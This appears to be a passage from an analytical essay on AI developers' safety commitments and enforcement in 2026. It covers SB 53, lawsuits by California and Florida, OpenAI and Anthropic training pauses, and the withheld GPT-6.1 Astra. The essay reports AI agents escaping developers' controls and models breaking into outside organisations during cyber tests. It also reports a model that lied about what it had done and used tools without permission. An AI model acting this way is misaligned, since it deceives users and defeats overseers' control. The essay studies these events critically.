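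Unreasonable wording is a poor excuse for not complying with SB 53, because each developer writes its own framework and may amend it. It is a more serious objection to some of the court orders that states have sought. In late September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi. Mowshowitz also quotes Sean Heelan, who argues that a developer should train its models this way only if it can guarantee that they won't interfere with other organisations. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if it were limited and the developer paid for it, but not if it could be catastrophic. The case for a strict rule therefore depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, which developers and their critics disagree about most.

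Legalism might also explain part of OpenAI's dispute with California. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the attorney general opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. He says in his complaint that OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of stonewalling and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

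If the state's description is accurate, OpenAI may have been hiding something, or its lawyers may have been showing the usual caution about documents that could become evidence against the company. A judge could help settle this by reading the redacted passages. Caution is the likelier explanation if they contain security details, and concealment is likelier if they mostly contain warnings from staff.

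### What developers gave up in 2026

Developers also did several things in 2026 that slowed them down or reduced their sales. The table lists the main ones and the cause of each that is best supported by the evidence.

| When the company announced it | What it did | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI slowed work on Astra until it had stronger safeguards | Its own safety framework, soon after an incident |
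| 18 August | OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic said it had paused some training and halted external cyber evaluations | Break-ins by its own models |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | Another escape by an agent |
| Late September | OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests, which also made it a worse product |

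OpenAI's decision to slow the release of its Astra model is the best evidence that a written commitment changed what a developer did. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow down until it had suitable safeguards. The company said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. By then OpenAI had named a different document as its framework under SB 53, so it was keeping a voluntary promise. California's formal investigation had not begun, so OpenAI was not responding to it, though it could probably see one coming.

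OpenAI delayed Astra only briefly. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company always intended to release the model eventually, and it did so in September while limiting access to the most powerful cyber tools. That limit could last longer than the delay, and OpenAI may lose some customers over it, but it also protects the company from the damage it would suffer if a customer used Astra in a serious attack.

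OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as Gonzales (2026) reported in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. No rule is known to have required the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company used the time to improve isolation, network controls, monitoring and alignment training. When it began moving paused work into more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment research. A company that had paused only for show would have been more likely to restart product work first.

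A pause is weaker evidence that a company is careful when less careful companies would have paused too. Suppose that after a widely reported attack, 90% of careful companies would pause, and so would 60% of those that care only about their reputation. A pause would then multiply the odds that the company is careful by 1.5. If there had been no attack and the figures were 30% and 3%, the same pause would multiply the odds by ten. Every decision in the table came within weeks of a publicised incident, so they are all closer to the first case. A long pause prompted only by a worrying internal test, with no recent publicised incident, would be much stronger evidence.

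OpenAI's September pause is harder to interpret. An agent had found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used it to query a public chatbot, a much smaller breach than the one in July. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training over it, which suggests that the company had become less tolerant of such behaviour. But the agent escaped after the August pause, which was meant to prevent escapes.

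### The model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that the new model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. She said it was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had or hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

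Commercial interest could explain much of this decision. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions. Sam Altman told CNBC that withholding the model was in the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also expected to recover part of its investment by training the same base model further.

But the decision had a downside for OpenAI. Mowshowitz thought it left Anthropic in a strong position, since Anthropic had just released a model he considered clearly ahead. OpenAI could instead have released GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning, or called it a preview. The safety tests may have been decisive, as the company's account suggests, but we can't tell from this case what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

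### Anthropic's pause

On 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Twelve days later, in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

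The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic saw its problem as different. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, and it attributed the break-ins to misconfigured evaluations. By that explanation, the fault lay mainly in the test environments, and the obvious response was to pause until engineers had repaired them. Anthropic's pause therefore looks like another reaction to an incident, and what the company gave up by pausing is unknown. Unlike pausing training, halting external evaluations also means that outsiders learn less about the models while the halt lasts.

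Axios observed that neither company was stopping development. Both were slowing or restricting particular work. Similarly, the most committed managers at the pulp mills cut pollution and repaired leaks but went on making pulp.

### OpenAI's change of position on California law

In August 2026 OpenAI called SB 53 an "important foundation" and asked California to strengthen it. OpenAI wanted monitoring during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from bypassing a developer's internal controls. Engadget described this as a reversal because OpenAI had opposed "the bill in 2024".

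In 2024 OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed. It took a milder position on the successor, SB 53, which did not exist until 2025. In August of that year it asked the governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with the federal government, which would have softened the law for those companies. OpenAI therefore moved from seeking exemptions to seeking new duties, which is a real change but a smaller one than supporting a bill it had once tried to defeat.

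OpenAI had little to lose from the request. It had already announced stricter monitoring and isolation for its models that month, so an amendment would have imposed most of the extra expense on competitors. New duties would also normally apply only to future conduct, so they would not have increased its liability for the July attack. OpenAI also wrote that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard, which would be cheaper for it than following different rules in each state.

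The proposal may still be a good one, because SB 53 probably did not cover the July attack and OpenAI's amendment would fill part of that gap. Gunningham and colleagues found that good regulation reassures the leading companies that less committed competitors will have to spend the money too. A developer that has paid for a safeguard may want its rivals to pay for the same safeguard out of self-interest, but the public still benefits if the safeguard works. OpenAI's sincerity will be easier to judge if legislators propose requiring something it has not already done, such as independent inspections of its training runs.

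### Enforcement so far

By late November 2026, California had not announced any action under SB 53. Its suit against OpenAI relies on older laws but could achieve more than an SB 53 fine would. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. If the state wins, a judge could impose specific safeguards, whereas SB 53 lets the developer choose them.

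The suit's financial penalties are harder to predict. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, so if the court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in which OpenAI says it lost control of agents as one violation, each defendant would pay no more than about $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every consumer OpenAI misled.

The European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents but had not announced any fines. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and how much those audits reveal will depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditors, as the Gujarat experiment showed.

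Other plaintiffs are also using general laws. Eight states have sued OpenAI over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to users, and the company replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that a coalition of nonprofit groups has sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company to try to block the development of their models. The five companies did not immediately respond. Private groups like these can't sue for penalties under SB 53.

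The nonprofit groups and Florida's attorney general quote the companies' own warnings about catastrophic risk as evidence against them, which is a natural way to prove that a company knew of a danger. But if this succeeds in court, lawyers will have a reason to advise developers to publish fewer warnings and investigate fewer suspicions. Legislators could reduce that effect by protecting prompt and complete disclosures, as the Clean Air Act programme did by lowering penalties for companies that reported their own violations. Short and Toffel's results suggest that such protection works best alongside frequent inspections.
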